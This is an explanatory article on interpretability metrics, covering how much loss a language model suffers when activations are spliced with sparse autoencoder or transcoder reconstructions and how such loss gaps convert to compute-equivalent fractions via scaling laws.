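# How much performance a language model loses when it runs only on labeled dictionary latents

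## What does it mean to run a language model only on labeled latents?

In a labeled-only run, researchers split one of a working language model's internal states into many components, delete the components that nobody has managed to describe in words, and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. The experiment is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) raised the question of how much performance is lost if "we use only the parts of the model that we can interpret".

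### Prediction and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard score for one such prediction is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{token that actually came next})$$

Loss is measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave 0.5, and 4.61 nats if it gave 0.01. Researchers average the loss over thousands of tokens. Pythia 160M, a small open model common in this field, averaged 3.19 nats per token on the prompts that Paulo and Belrose (2025) chose for *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 4% would have about the same loss. When researchers alter a model, the loss gap is the altered model's loss minus the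 original's.

### The residual stream and the MLP block

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions to it. The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP block, a small feedforward network (MLP is short for multilayer perceptron), processes the vector at its own position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer roughly like this:

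$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}},\ \text{earlier positions})$$
$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final sum. An "activation" is any vector the model computes along the way, such as the residual stream at some layer or the output of one MLP block.

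The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves, because most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore look for units that are easier to interpret.

### Dictionaries

A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose weighted sum approximates an activation, with nearly all the weights at zero on any given token. Each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, has a fixed output direction and an activation value that changes from token to token.

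The most common dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of latent values $z$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total size of $z$, which pushes most latents to zero. The penalty also shrinks the values that should stay large, so Gao and colleagues dropped it and used a different encoder, $z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. Their largest dictionary, for GPT-4, has 16 million latents. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries for Pythia 160M keep 32 latents active on each token, and their transcoder has 32,768 latents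 in total.

A transcoder uses the same two steps with a different target. It takes the input of an MLP block and tries to produce the block's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \;\approx\; \text{MLP}(x)$$

A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal state using latents, while a transcoder replaces part of the model's computation. Newer transcoders, such as the cross-layer transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), let one latent contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

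### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary can have 16 million latents, too many for people to label by hand, so another language model writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded a dictionary's activations over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 snippets on which the latent was active, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write a short description. They then tested the descriptions with detection scoring, in which a scoring model uses the description to tell activating snippets from non-activating ones. In fuzzing, the scoring model instead judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet are the ones that activated the latent. The older simulation scoring measures how well predicted activation strengths correlate with the true ones. Every latent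 gets a label and a score, so researchers have to choose the minimum score at which a latent counts as labeled. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), the labels of dictionaries with about 32,000 latents scored 0.72 on average, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.8 would therefore reduce the share of latents that count as labeled from three quarters to one quarter.

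The set of latents that count as labeled can also change for less defensible reasons, such as the random draw of example snippets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored roughly 250 latents in each of two models while varying the text corpus, the draw of snippets, the labeling model and the wording of the labels. Average scores barely changed in most conditions. But for three of the four scoring methods, the ten or twenty best latents on one random draw overlapped with the best on another about as much as expected by chance. This comparison covered only the top of the ranking, and a lower threshold may give a different result. Still, the percentage of latents that count as labeled could stay steady while the particular latents kept in a labeled-only run change with every draw.

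A latent with a low score can still be meaningful. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model more likely to output words about reputation. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, but no simple property of the input text predicts when it is active, and its detection score was only 0.6. It would count as unlabeled under most thresholds.

### The activation in four parts

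Once someone has fixed a threshold, every latent belongs either to the labeled set $L$ or to the unlabeled set $U$. Write $z_i$ for the activation value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its output direction. Any activation then splits like this:

$$x = b + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in L} z_i d_i}_{\text{labeled latents}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in U} z_i d_i}_{\text{unlabeled latents}} + \underbrace{e}_{\text{error term}}$$

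*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this equation without splitting the latents by label. The bias $b$ is the same on every token, so it carries no information about the text. The error term $e$ is whatever the whole dictionary fails to reconstruct, $x - \hat{x}$, so the equation holds exactly for any dictionary. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map from the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, so the error isn't just noise.

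For a transcoder, the left-hand side is the output of the MLP block. Some transcoders add another term. The one Paulo and Belrose trained includes a direct linear map from the block's input to its output, which doesn't belong to any latent.

Researchers test any of these parts by splicing, which means stopping the model's computation at one layer, replacing the activation with a version that lacks some of the terms, and running the remaining layers on the result. If they put all the terms back, the model's outputs don't change. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, insert their autoencoders with the error term held fixed and get the original model's outputs. They can then delete one latent by setting its activation value to zero and leaving everything else unchanged.

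Four runs follow from the equation.

- **Original run.** The later layers receive $x$.
- **Full-dictionary run.** They receive $\hat{x}$, with all latents kept and the error term gone.
- **Labeled-only run.** They receive $b + \sum_{i \in L} z_i d_i$. The error term and every unlabeled latent are gone.
- **Label-simulated run.** They receive $b + \sum_i \hat{z}_i d_i$, where each $\hat{z}_i$ is a prediction that another language model makes from the latent's label and the text. The dictionary's encoder plays no part, but its decoder stays.

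Paulo and Belrose carried out the last kind by asking Llama 3 Instruct 8B to rate, from zero to ten, how strongly each latent should be active at the end of a given text. They took the probability-weighted average of the ratings, rescaled it and passed it to the decoder. In the complete version, they simulated every latent, even those with poor labels. In the partial versions, they simulated some latents and left the others at their true values, so unlabeled content could still reach the model.

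The labeled-only run is a much easier test than the label-simulated run. It still uses the encoder, so a labeled latent keeps its exact activation value even where its label is wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score even though it is far too broad. In a labeled-only run, this latent would still activate only at the end of the right phrases, so the bad label would not affect the model's performance. In a label-simulated run, it would activate at every "stop".

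### One token through the four runs

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and can choose from only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the". Its activation at the spliced layer has three numbers, one per token. The later layers only convert these numbers into probabilities, by raising $e$ (the base of natural logarithms) to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. The dictionary has four latents, three of which have labels that passed the threshold.

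| Part of the activation | Value × direction | Contribution (Paris, Lyon, the) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | | (0, 0, 1) |
| Labeled: "places in France" | 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 0) |
| Labeled: "a name comes next" | 1 × (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Labeled: "French food and wine" | 0 × (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Unlabeled latent | 1 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0.6, −0.8, 0) |
| Error term | | (0.4, −0.2, 0) |
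| Sum | | (3.0, 0.5, 0) |

The original model gives "Paris" a probability of 88%. Removing the error term lowers this to 82%. The unlabeled latent separates the capital from other French cities, so without it "Paris" drops to 57% and "Lyon" becomes more likely. In the label-simulated run, the predictor underestimates "places in France" at 1.5, predicts "a name comes next" correctly, and wrongly sets "French food and wine" to 1 because the text mentions France. With these values, the model prefers "Lyon" to "Paris".

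| Run | Activation passed on | Probability of "Paris" | Loss (nats) | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.0, 0.5, 0) | 88% | 0.124 | 0 |
| Full-dictionary | (2.6, 0.7, 0) | 82% | 0.202 | 0.08 |
| Labeled-only | (2.0, 1.5, 0) | 57% | 0.555 | 0.43 |
| Label-simulated | (1.2, 1.9, 0) | 30% | 1.198 | 1.07 |

On a single real token the order can differ, because a deleted part may have been pushing the model toward a wrong answer, so the experiments average over many tokens. Researchers often restate the average gap in one of two ways. One is loss recovered, a fraction that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measures against zeroing the whole activation. The other is the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally weak model.

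### Why counting labels is not enough

Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random latents from a transcoder for Pythia-410M and looked at the texts that activated each one most. They found a clear pattern for 41, a possible pattern for 8 and none for 1. This doesn't mean that researchers understand about 80% of what that MLP block does, because some latents affect the output more than others. In the invented example, three of the four latents have labels, but the fourth accounts for most of the model's preference for "Paris" over "Lyon".

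A count gives every latent the same weight, whether it is active on one token in a million or on half of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied very active latents, which other researchers had suspected were an accident of training, and concluded that they serve a function in the model. Zero is the ordinary value for a latent that is almost always off but an unusual one for a latent that is usually on, so when a very active latent is deleted by setting it to zero, some of the damage may come from giving the later layers unusual input. The common alternative is to replace the latent with its average value.

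The count also leaves out the error term altogether, because the error is not a latent and nobody tries to label it.

Gao and colleagues proposed their test because each of the usual measures is incomplete. A full-dictionary run can have a small loss gap even when nobody understands the latents, and latents with good label scores may account for little of the model's behavior. Simulating the latents from their explanations and then measuring the loss checks both the explanations and how much of the model's behavior they account for. It penalizes explanations that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. In their first attempt, on GPT-2 small, explanations made of simple token patterns captured more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens do.

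### What a splice leaves untouched

The splice changes the network at only one point. The layers before and after it are unchanged and still run on ordinary, unlabeled neurons. In a full-dictionary or labeled-only run, the encoder computes the latent values from the earlier layers' output. A small loss gap in a labeled-only run would mean that the labeled latents carry most of what the later layers need from that point. It would not explain how the earlier layers produce the latent values or what the later layers do with them.

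The effect of a replacement depends on which activation is replaced. In the residual stream, everything the earlier layers computed at a position passes through the splice, so any component the replacement omits has no other route to later layers at that position. When a transcoder replaces an MLP block, only that block's addition to the stream changes, and the rest of the stream bypasses it. Gao and colleagues spliced into the residual stream, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Paulo and Belrose tried both kinds of replacement at the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They limited the transcoder replacement to a single MLP block because they expected rewriting all the blocks at once to make the model completely unusable.

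## How is the lost performance measured and converted into training compute?

Researchers report the performance lost to a splice in several units, and the same splice can look harmless in one and severe in another. Gao and colleagues give two figures for their GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents. It scores 98.2% on the usual scale, where 100% would be a perfect replacement. But with the autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures come from a run that keeps every latent, labeled or not.

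### The loss gap

The loss gap is $L_{\text{alt}} - L_0$, where $L_0$ is the original model's average loss on a text and $L_{\text{alt}}$ is the altered model's. If the gap is $g$ nats, the altered model gives the correct token $e^{-g}$ times its original probability, on a geometric average over tokens. A gap of 0.127 nats lowers that probability by 12%, and a gap of 1 nat lowers it by 63%.

To find out how much worse the model predicts, researchers have to run it and measure the loss. The squared error that they minimize when training the dictionary is not a reliable substitute, because even a small error can fall on the part of the activation that the later layers need. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and loss gap as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed fixed. But the power law no longer held when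 they changed that number after training, and their TopK dictionaries had smaller loss gaps than other kinds of dictionary with the same squared error.

### KL divergence

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two models' complete predictions:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

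Here $P(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$, $Q(v)$ is the altered model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

When the invented model completes "The capital of France is", the original gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" probabilities of 88%, 7% and 4%, and the labeled-only run gives them 57%, 35% and 8%. The KL divergence is 0.24 nats whichever token comes next. The loss gap is 0.43 nats if the next token is "Paris", −1.57 if it is "Lyon" and −0.57 if it is "the". Weighted by the original model's probabilities, these three gaps average 0.24 nats. In general, the KL divergence is the expected loss gap on text sampled from the original model.

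On text written by people, loss and KL divergence can disagree. If the original model was confidently wrong, damage that makes it less confident lowers the loss but raises the KL divergence. The KL divergence also rises when probability moves from one wrong token to another, although the loss stays the same. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether a dictionary reproduces a model, including its mistakes. It is less useful for comparing the altered model with other trained models, because scaling laws usually relate training compute to loss.

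### Loss recovered and its baseline

A gap of 0.3 nats is hard to judge on its own. The usual remedy is to divide it by the damage from ablating the whole activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{alt}} - L_0}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_0}$$

$L_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss after ablation, and most papers ablate by setting the activation to zero. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the spliced model 3 and the ablated model 13. The loss recovered is then $1 - 1/11$, or 91%.

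A score of 91% overstates how much the dictionary keeps, because the denominator is the 11 nats of loss added by wiping out the residual stream, which leaves the model hardly able to predict at all. A much weaker model with a loss of 3 nats, used in place of the original, would also score 91%.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports raw losses for Gemma-7B that show how poor the zero-ablation baseline is. The original model had a loss of 2.54. A model that gave each of Gemma's about 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 12.45, and zeroing the residual stream at the last layer produces the same loss. Zeroing it at the three earlier layers tested produced losses of 16.2, 30.4 and 19.6, far worse than random guessing, probably because the remaining layers turn an input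 unlike anything from training into confident wrong predictions.

A high ablated loss makes high scores easy to get. At layer 13, where the ablated loss is 30.4, a splice that left Gemma guessing the next token uniformly at random would recover 64% of the loss.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that mean ablation is a better baseline than zero ablation. A dictionary with no active latents still adds its bias, which tends to approximate the average activation, so it gets a positive score under zero ablation but tends to score near zero under mean ablation. One of their autoencoders, which replaces the output of the MLP block at layer 6, has only 0.2 active latents per token on average, yet it recovers 42% of the loss under zero ablation. If its loss is used in place of the mean-ablated loss, the score of another autoencoder at the same site, with about 17 active latents, drops from 75% to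 57%.

Changing the baseline doesn't solve a further problem, which is that the denominator differs from site to site. Here is what it does to three of the standard autoencoders that they compared with their gated ones:

- At layer 6 of the residual stream, an autoencoder with a loss gap of 0.285 nats recovers 97.9%.
- At layer 13 of the residual stream, an autoencoder with a larger gap, 0.358 nats, gets a higher score, 98.7%, because zeroing the stream there does about twice as much damage.
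- At the MLP block of layer 13, an autoencoder with a gap of only 0.016 nats recovers 64%. Deleting the whole block costs Gemma just 0.045 nats, so even a tiny gap is a large share of the possible damage.

For this reason they suggest that the raw loss gap may be more informative for comparing sites in the same model. The choice of measure matters less at a single site, where the original and ablated losses are constants, so the raw gap, the zero-ablation score and the mean-ablation score all rank a set of dictionaries in the same order. The baseline becomes a problem when someone reads the score as an absolute measure of how much of the model the dictionary captures.

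Some authors use a similar name for a different quantity. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the loss gap by the original loss:

$$\text{CE}_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{alt}} - L_0}{L_0} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{alt}}}{L_0}$$

For losses of 2 and 3, this formula gives 50%, compared with 91% from the zero-ablation formula. On Gemma, the MLP autoencoder that recovers 64% by the usual formula would score 99% by this one. The post warns against comparing such scores across papers without converting them. It also notes that the score depends on each model's original loss, which can distort comparisons between models.

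Converting a published score back into nats requires the original and ablated losses. A score of 98.2%, for example, means that the loss gap is 1.8% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the residual stream. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, the gap would be 0.18 nats. At layer 13 of Gemma, where it raised the loss by 28 nats, the gap would be 0.5 nats.

### Why Gao and colleagues turned to training compute

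The same loss gap in nats represents more damage to a strong model than to a weak one. Early in training, a language model's loss falls quickly as it learns which words are common and which tend to follow each other. Later improvements are smaller and take far more compute. A splice that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.5 may therefore undo most of a long training run, while the same increase from 4.5 undoes only a short stretch of early training.

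Gao and colleagues objected that zero ablation of the residual stream damages the model so much that even a very poor explanation of the model gets a high score. They proposed estimating how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. That amount, as a share of the original model's pretraining compute, is the compute-equivalent fraction. They put it at 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder and reported the 98.2% score only in a footnote.

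With the autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4 performs like a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute, so the loss is equivalent to a 90% reduction in compute, not a 10% one. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the figure in this sense, as "just 10%" of GPT-4's pretraining compute, when describing the performance lost by using autoencoders.

### From a loss gap to a share of compute

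The conversion needs a scaling law, an equation fitted to the losses of many models trained with different amounts of compute. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. The rest, $L - E$, is the reducible loss.

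Let $C_0$ be the original model's compute and $C_1$ the compute of a model that matches the altered one. Then

$$L_0 - E = a\,C_0^{-b}, \qquad L_0 + \text{gap} - E = a\,C_1^{-b}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes $a$:

$$1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{L_0 - E} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_0}\right)^{-b}$$

and solving for the ratio gives the compute-equivalent fraction:

$$\frac{C_1}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{L_0 - E}\right)^{-1/b}$$

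The fraction depends on the gap relative to the reducible loss, and the exponent makes it fall steeply. The best-known constants come from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. They fitted the loss as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad E = 1.69,\ \alpha = 0.34,\ \beta = 0.28$$

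Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. If a developer always picks the combination of size and data that gives the lowest loss for the available compute, this law reduces to the simpler one above, with

$$b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta} \approx 0.154$$

The exponent $-1/b$ is then about −6.5, so a 10% increase in the reducible loss leaves 54% of the compute, and a 43% increase leaves 10%.

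The same loss gap can therefore mean very different things. With a gap of 0.127 nats and a reducible loss of 0.3, the fraction is

$$\left(1 + \frac{0.127}{0.3}\right)^{-6.5} \approx 10\%$$

If the reducible loss is 1.0, the same gap leaves about 46%.

In the example with losses of 2, 3 and 13, the reducible loss is 0.31 and the gap is 1. The spliced model, which recovered 91% of the loss, is equivalent to a model trained with about 0.009% of the compute. The exact number is unreliable because it assumes the curve holds over four orders of magnitude, but no plausible change to the constants would bring the fraction near 91%.

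### How far the result depends on the floor

Researchers can't observe $E$ directly. They estimate it by extending a fitted curve toward unlimited compute, so the estimate depends on the fitting method and the data. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla law to data they reconstructed from the original paper's plots. They estimated $E \approx 1.82$, and their exponents imply $b \approx 0.178$.

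The model with a reducible loss of 0.3 has an original loss of 1.99. Changing only $b$ to the new value raises the fraction from 10% to 14%. But the new floor is also higher, which shrinks the reducible loss from 0.3 to 0.17. With both changes, the fraction drops to about 4%. For the model with a reducible loss of 1.0, the fraction only rises from 46% to 47%, because the two changes nearly cancel.

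The conversion is least reliable for the strongest models. Their loss is close to the floor $E$, so a small error in $E$ changes their reducible loss by a large percentage. If the original loss is below $E$, which can easily happen on predictable text such as computer code, the formula is meaningless.

The Chinchilla floor is also specific to a kind of text and a tokenizer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list an original loss of 1.97 for Pythia-2.8B and 2.54 for Gemma-7B. Measured against that floor, the smaller and older Pythia would seem much closer to perfect prediction than Gemma, and a gap of 0.127 nats would leave Pythia with 9% of its compute and Gemma with 41%. Most of this difference is probably an artifact, because the two models use different tokenizers and the researchers ran Pythia on sequences of 2,048 tokens and Gemma on 1,024.

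### Three ways to find the equivalent model

Gao and colleagues define the measure as the relative amount of pretraining compute needed to train a model of comparable loss. This definition doesn't specify the comparison model. It could be a compute-optimal model, which is both smaller and trained on less data, a checkpoint (a copy of the same model saved partway through training), or a smaller model trained on the same data.

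The two-variable Chinchilla law gives an idea of how much this choice matters. Take a compute-optimal model with a loss of 2.00. Of its reducible loss of 0.31, 0.14 comes from its limited size and 0.17 from its limited data. For a checkpoint only the amount of data changes, so the whole gap has to come from the data term:

$$\frac{C_1}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{0.17}\right)^{-1/0.28}$$

For a smaller model trained on the same data, the size term has to supply the gap:

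$$\frac{C_1}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{0.14}\right)^{-1/0.34}$$

| Comparison model | Gap of 0.127 nats | Gap of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal model | 11% | 0.009% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 14% | 0.1% |
| Smaller model, same data | 15% | 0.2% |

The compute-optimal fraction is always the lowest, because a compute-optimal model is by definition the one that reaches a given loss with the least training compute. The choice of comparison hardly matters when the gap is small, but at a gap of 1 nat the fractions differ by a factor of more than 20. A fraction well below 1% therefore means little unless the researchers say which comparison they used.

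**The compute-optimal curve** needs only one equation, but it assumes that the original model lies on the curve, and many models don't. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal, because a small model takes less compute to run. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have taken less compute to train. The formula treats that smaller amount as 100%, so the resulting percentage is too high as a share of the training compute the developer actually used.

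The curve must also come from models of the same kind, tested on the same text. Only OpenAI could do this for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues had access to a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, while outsiders have to use constants from another model family. The context lengths must match too. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, and a model has a higher loss with so little text than on a long document, so a curve measured on long documents would not fit. The short contexts also mean that their 10% figure can't reflect any damage to the model's use of information from hundreds of tokens earlier.

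Researchers can also use **earlier checkpoints** of the original model to convert the lost performance into training compute without borrowed constants. They test these saved copies on the same text as the altered model and look for the one with the same loss. Each training step uses about the same compute, so a match at step 10,000 of 100,000 means the altered model performs like one trained with about 10% of the compute. Paulo and Belrose made this comparison for Pythia 160M, whose checkpoints are public.

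Comparing the altered model with checkpoints also overstates its fraction of training compute. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each update to the model, toward the end of training, which reduces the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of the run comes before this drop, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose training was planned to end there. The altered model therefore matches a later checkpoint than it should.

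A checkpoint comparison can also have more than one answer, because the loss on a particular text doesn't fall steadily, and a small model may even get worse late in training. If a model has a loss of 3.4 after 20% of its training, 3.3 after 50% and 3.4 again after 80%, an altered model with a loss of 3.4 matches both the 20% and 80% checkpoints. Early in training, the checkpoints may be too far apart. Much of the loss disappears in the first 1% of training, so if the developers saved a copy only every 1% or so, a badly damaged model can only be placed somewhere before the first useful checkpoint.

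**A smaller model trained on the same data** has gone through the whole learning-rate schedule, so it doesn't have the checkpoint's bias. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so matching a model a quarter of the size gives a fraction of about 25%. The method needs a family of models that differ only in size. These families usually have only a handful of models, each two or three times as large as the one below, so researchers have to interpolate between them. If a badly damaged model does worse than the smallest one, the comparison gives only an upper limit on the fraction.

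All three comparisons match models on average loss alone. Two models with the same average loss can fail on different tokens, and the comparisons don't show whether a given share of training compute corresponds to the same share of capability.

### What the conversion gives for published autoencoders

The Gemma results provide a practical test of how loss recovered relates to the compute-equivalent fraction. The losses in the table below come from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and the last column applies the formula with the original Chinchilla constants. Those constants weren't fitted to Gemma, so the fractions are rough.

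| Replaced activation in Gemma-7B | Autoencoder | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | Gated, 46 active latents | 0.031 | 99.8% | 79% |
| Residual stream, layer 6 | Standard, 25 active latents | 0.285 | 97.9% | 15% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | Standard, 30 active latents | 0.358 | 98.7% | 10% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | Standard, 46 active latents | 0.350 | 98.0% | 11% |
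| Residual stream, layer 27 | Standard, 63 active latents | 3.782 | 61.8% | 0.002% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | Standard, 45 active latents | 0.016 | 64.1% | 88% |

At layers 13 and 20, scores of 98% to 99% correspond to compute fractions of about 10%, close to GPT-4's 98.2% and 10%. GPT-4's two figures are therefore consistent with each other. The two formulas typically give such values when a residual-stream splice raises the reducible loss by about two fifths.

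The autoencoders in the last two rows, at layer 27 of the residual stream and at the MLP block of layer 13, recover about the same share of the loss, but the first nearly destroys the model's performance and the second barely affects it. By the same formula, deleting the MLP block completely would still leave Gemma equivalent to a model trained with about 72% of its compute. Even a useless replacement could therefore score high, so the autoencoder's 88% isn't evidence of a good dictionary. A compute-equivalent fraction for a single block needs a baseline too, such as the fraction that remains after deletion. The baseline hardly matters for a residual-stream splice, because the fraction after zero ablation is practically zero.

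The formula fails for one group of results. At layer 27, Gemma's loss went down when the researchers replaced the attention output with reconstructions from a standard autoencoder. One of these autoencoders had almost no active latents and still lowered the loss from 2.54 to 2.43, for a loss recovered of 121%. By the compute formula, that improvement is equivalent to training Gemma with 2.5 times the compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to their text, which differed from the text Google had used to train Gemma. On their text, replacing the attention output with its average happened to lower the loss. A smaller mismatch could go unnoticed, because it could make a splice look less harmful than it is without pushing the score above 100%.

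### The dispute over which number to report

In an informal discussion after the GPT-4 result, one interpretability researcher extrapolated from Chinchilla curves and guessed that most autoencoders would reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with 1% to 10% of the original compute, or less. The researcher considered GPT-4's 10% the best result so far and would have been surprised by 50% for any model good enough to have much performance to lose. The researcher had to guess because many papers left out the original loss or the baseline needed to convert their scores.

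The standard autoencoders at layers 6, 13 and 20 of Gemma reach 10% to 15%, at or slightly above the top of that range, and the one at the last layer is far below it. The gated autoencoder at layer 6 reaches 79%, which doesn't fit the guess. That figure depends on borrowed constants, but it would still be 53% if Gemma's reducible loss were only 0.3 nats instead of 0.85. However, layer 6 is early in the network, so a good result there doesn't imply that the same method would do as well in later layers.

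Other researchers in the discussion agreed that splices lose performance equivalent to a lot of training compute and that zero ablation gives misleadingly high scores. They disagreed about what should replace zero ablation. The compute-equivalent fraction puts weak and strong models on a common scale, which neither the loss gap nor the KL divergence does. The objections to it are mostly practical. It requires facts about other language models as well as the dictionary, and a suitable scaling curve is hard to find, so some prefer to report the raw loss gap. A paper can support both measures by reporting the original loss, the altered loss and the text used, so that others can calculate the fraction later with a better curve.

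A more basic objection is that researchers should judge a dictionary by what they can do with it, because it can be useful even if splicing it in lowers performance to that of a model trained with much less compute. Karvonen and colleagues provide some evidence that loss is a poor guide to usefulness. They compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, recovered less of the loss than TopK autoencoders but did best on five of the eight measures, including how cleanly the dictionary separates different concepts. A dictionary can also recover all of the loss without being informative. As Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly. Its loss gap would be zero and its compute-equivalent fraction 100%, but researchers would learn nothing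 from it about how the activations are structured.

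## How much is lost when only the error term is removed?

No real dictionary reconstructs an activation perfectly, so a model loses some performance even when every latent is kept. In recent full-dictionary runs, removing the error term in the middle of a small or medium-sized open model raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. Splicing dictionaries into several layers at once hurts performance far more. In one 8-billion-parameter model, using five dictionaries made the predictions worse than guessing from token frequencies alone.

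### Loss gaps of recent dictionaries

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders for the middle layer of a range of open models. Each keeps 64 latents active per token and has four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained similar dictionaries on far more text. Neuronpedia's web page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* reports test results for one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 2 models.

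| Model | Latents | Dictionary's training text | Original loss | Loss gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | Wikipedia | 3.96 | 0.081 | Delisle and Tan |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | Wikipedia | 3.95 | 0.159 | Delisle and Tan |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | Wikipedia | 3.19 | 0.108 | Delisle and Tan |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | Wikipedia | 2.97 | 0.238 | Delisle and Tan |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | Wikipedia | 2.73 | 0.089 | Delisle and Tan |
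| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | Wikipedia | 2.51 | 0.115 | Delisle and Tan |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | Wikipedia | 2.88 | 0.080 | Delisle and Tan |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | Wikipedia | 3.11 | 0.089 | Delisle and Tan |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | The Pile (mixed text) | 2.94 | 0.11 | Neuronpedia |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18,432 | RedPajama (mixed text) | 2.48 | about 0.12 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | RedPajama (mixed text) | 2.55 | over 0.18 | Chen and colleagues |

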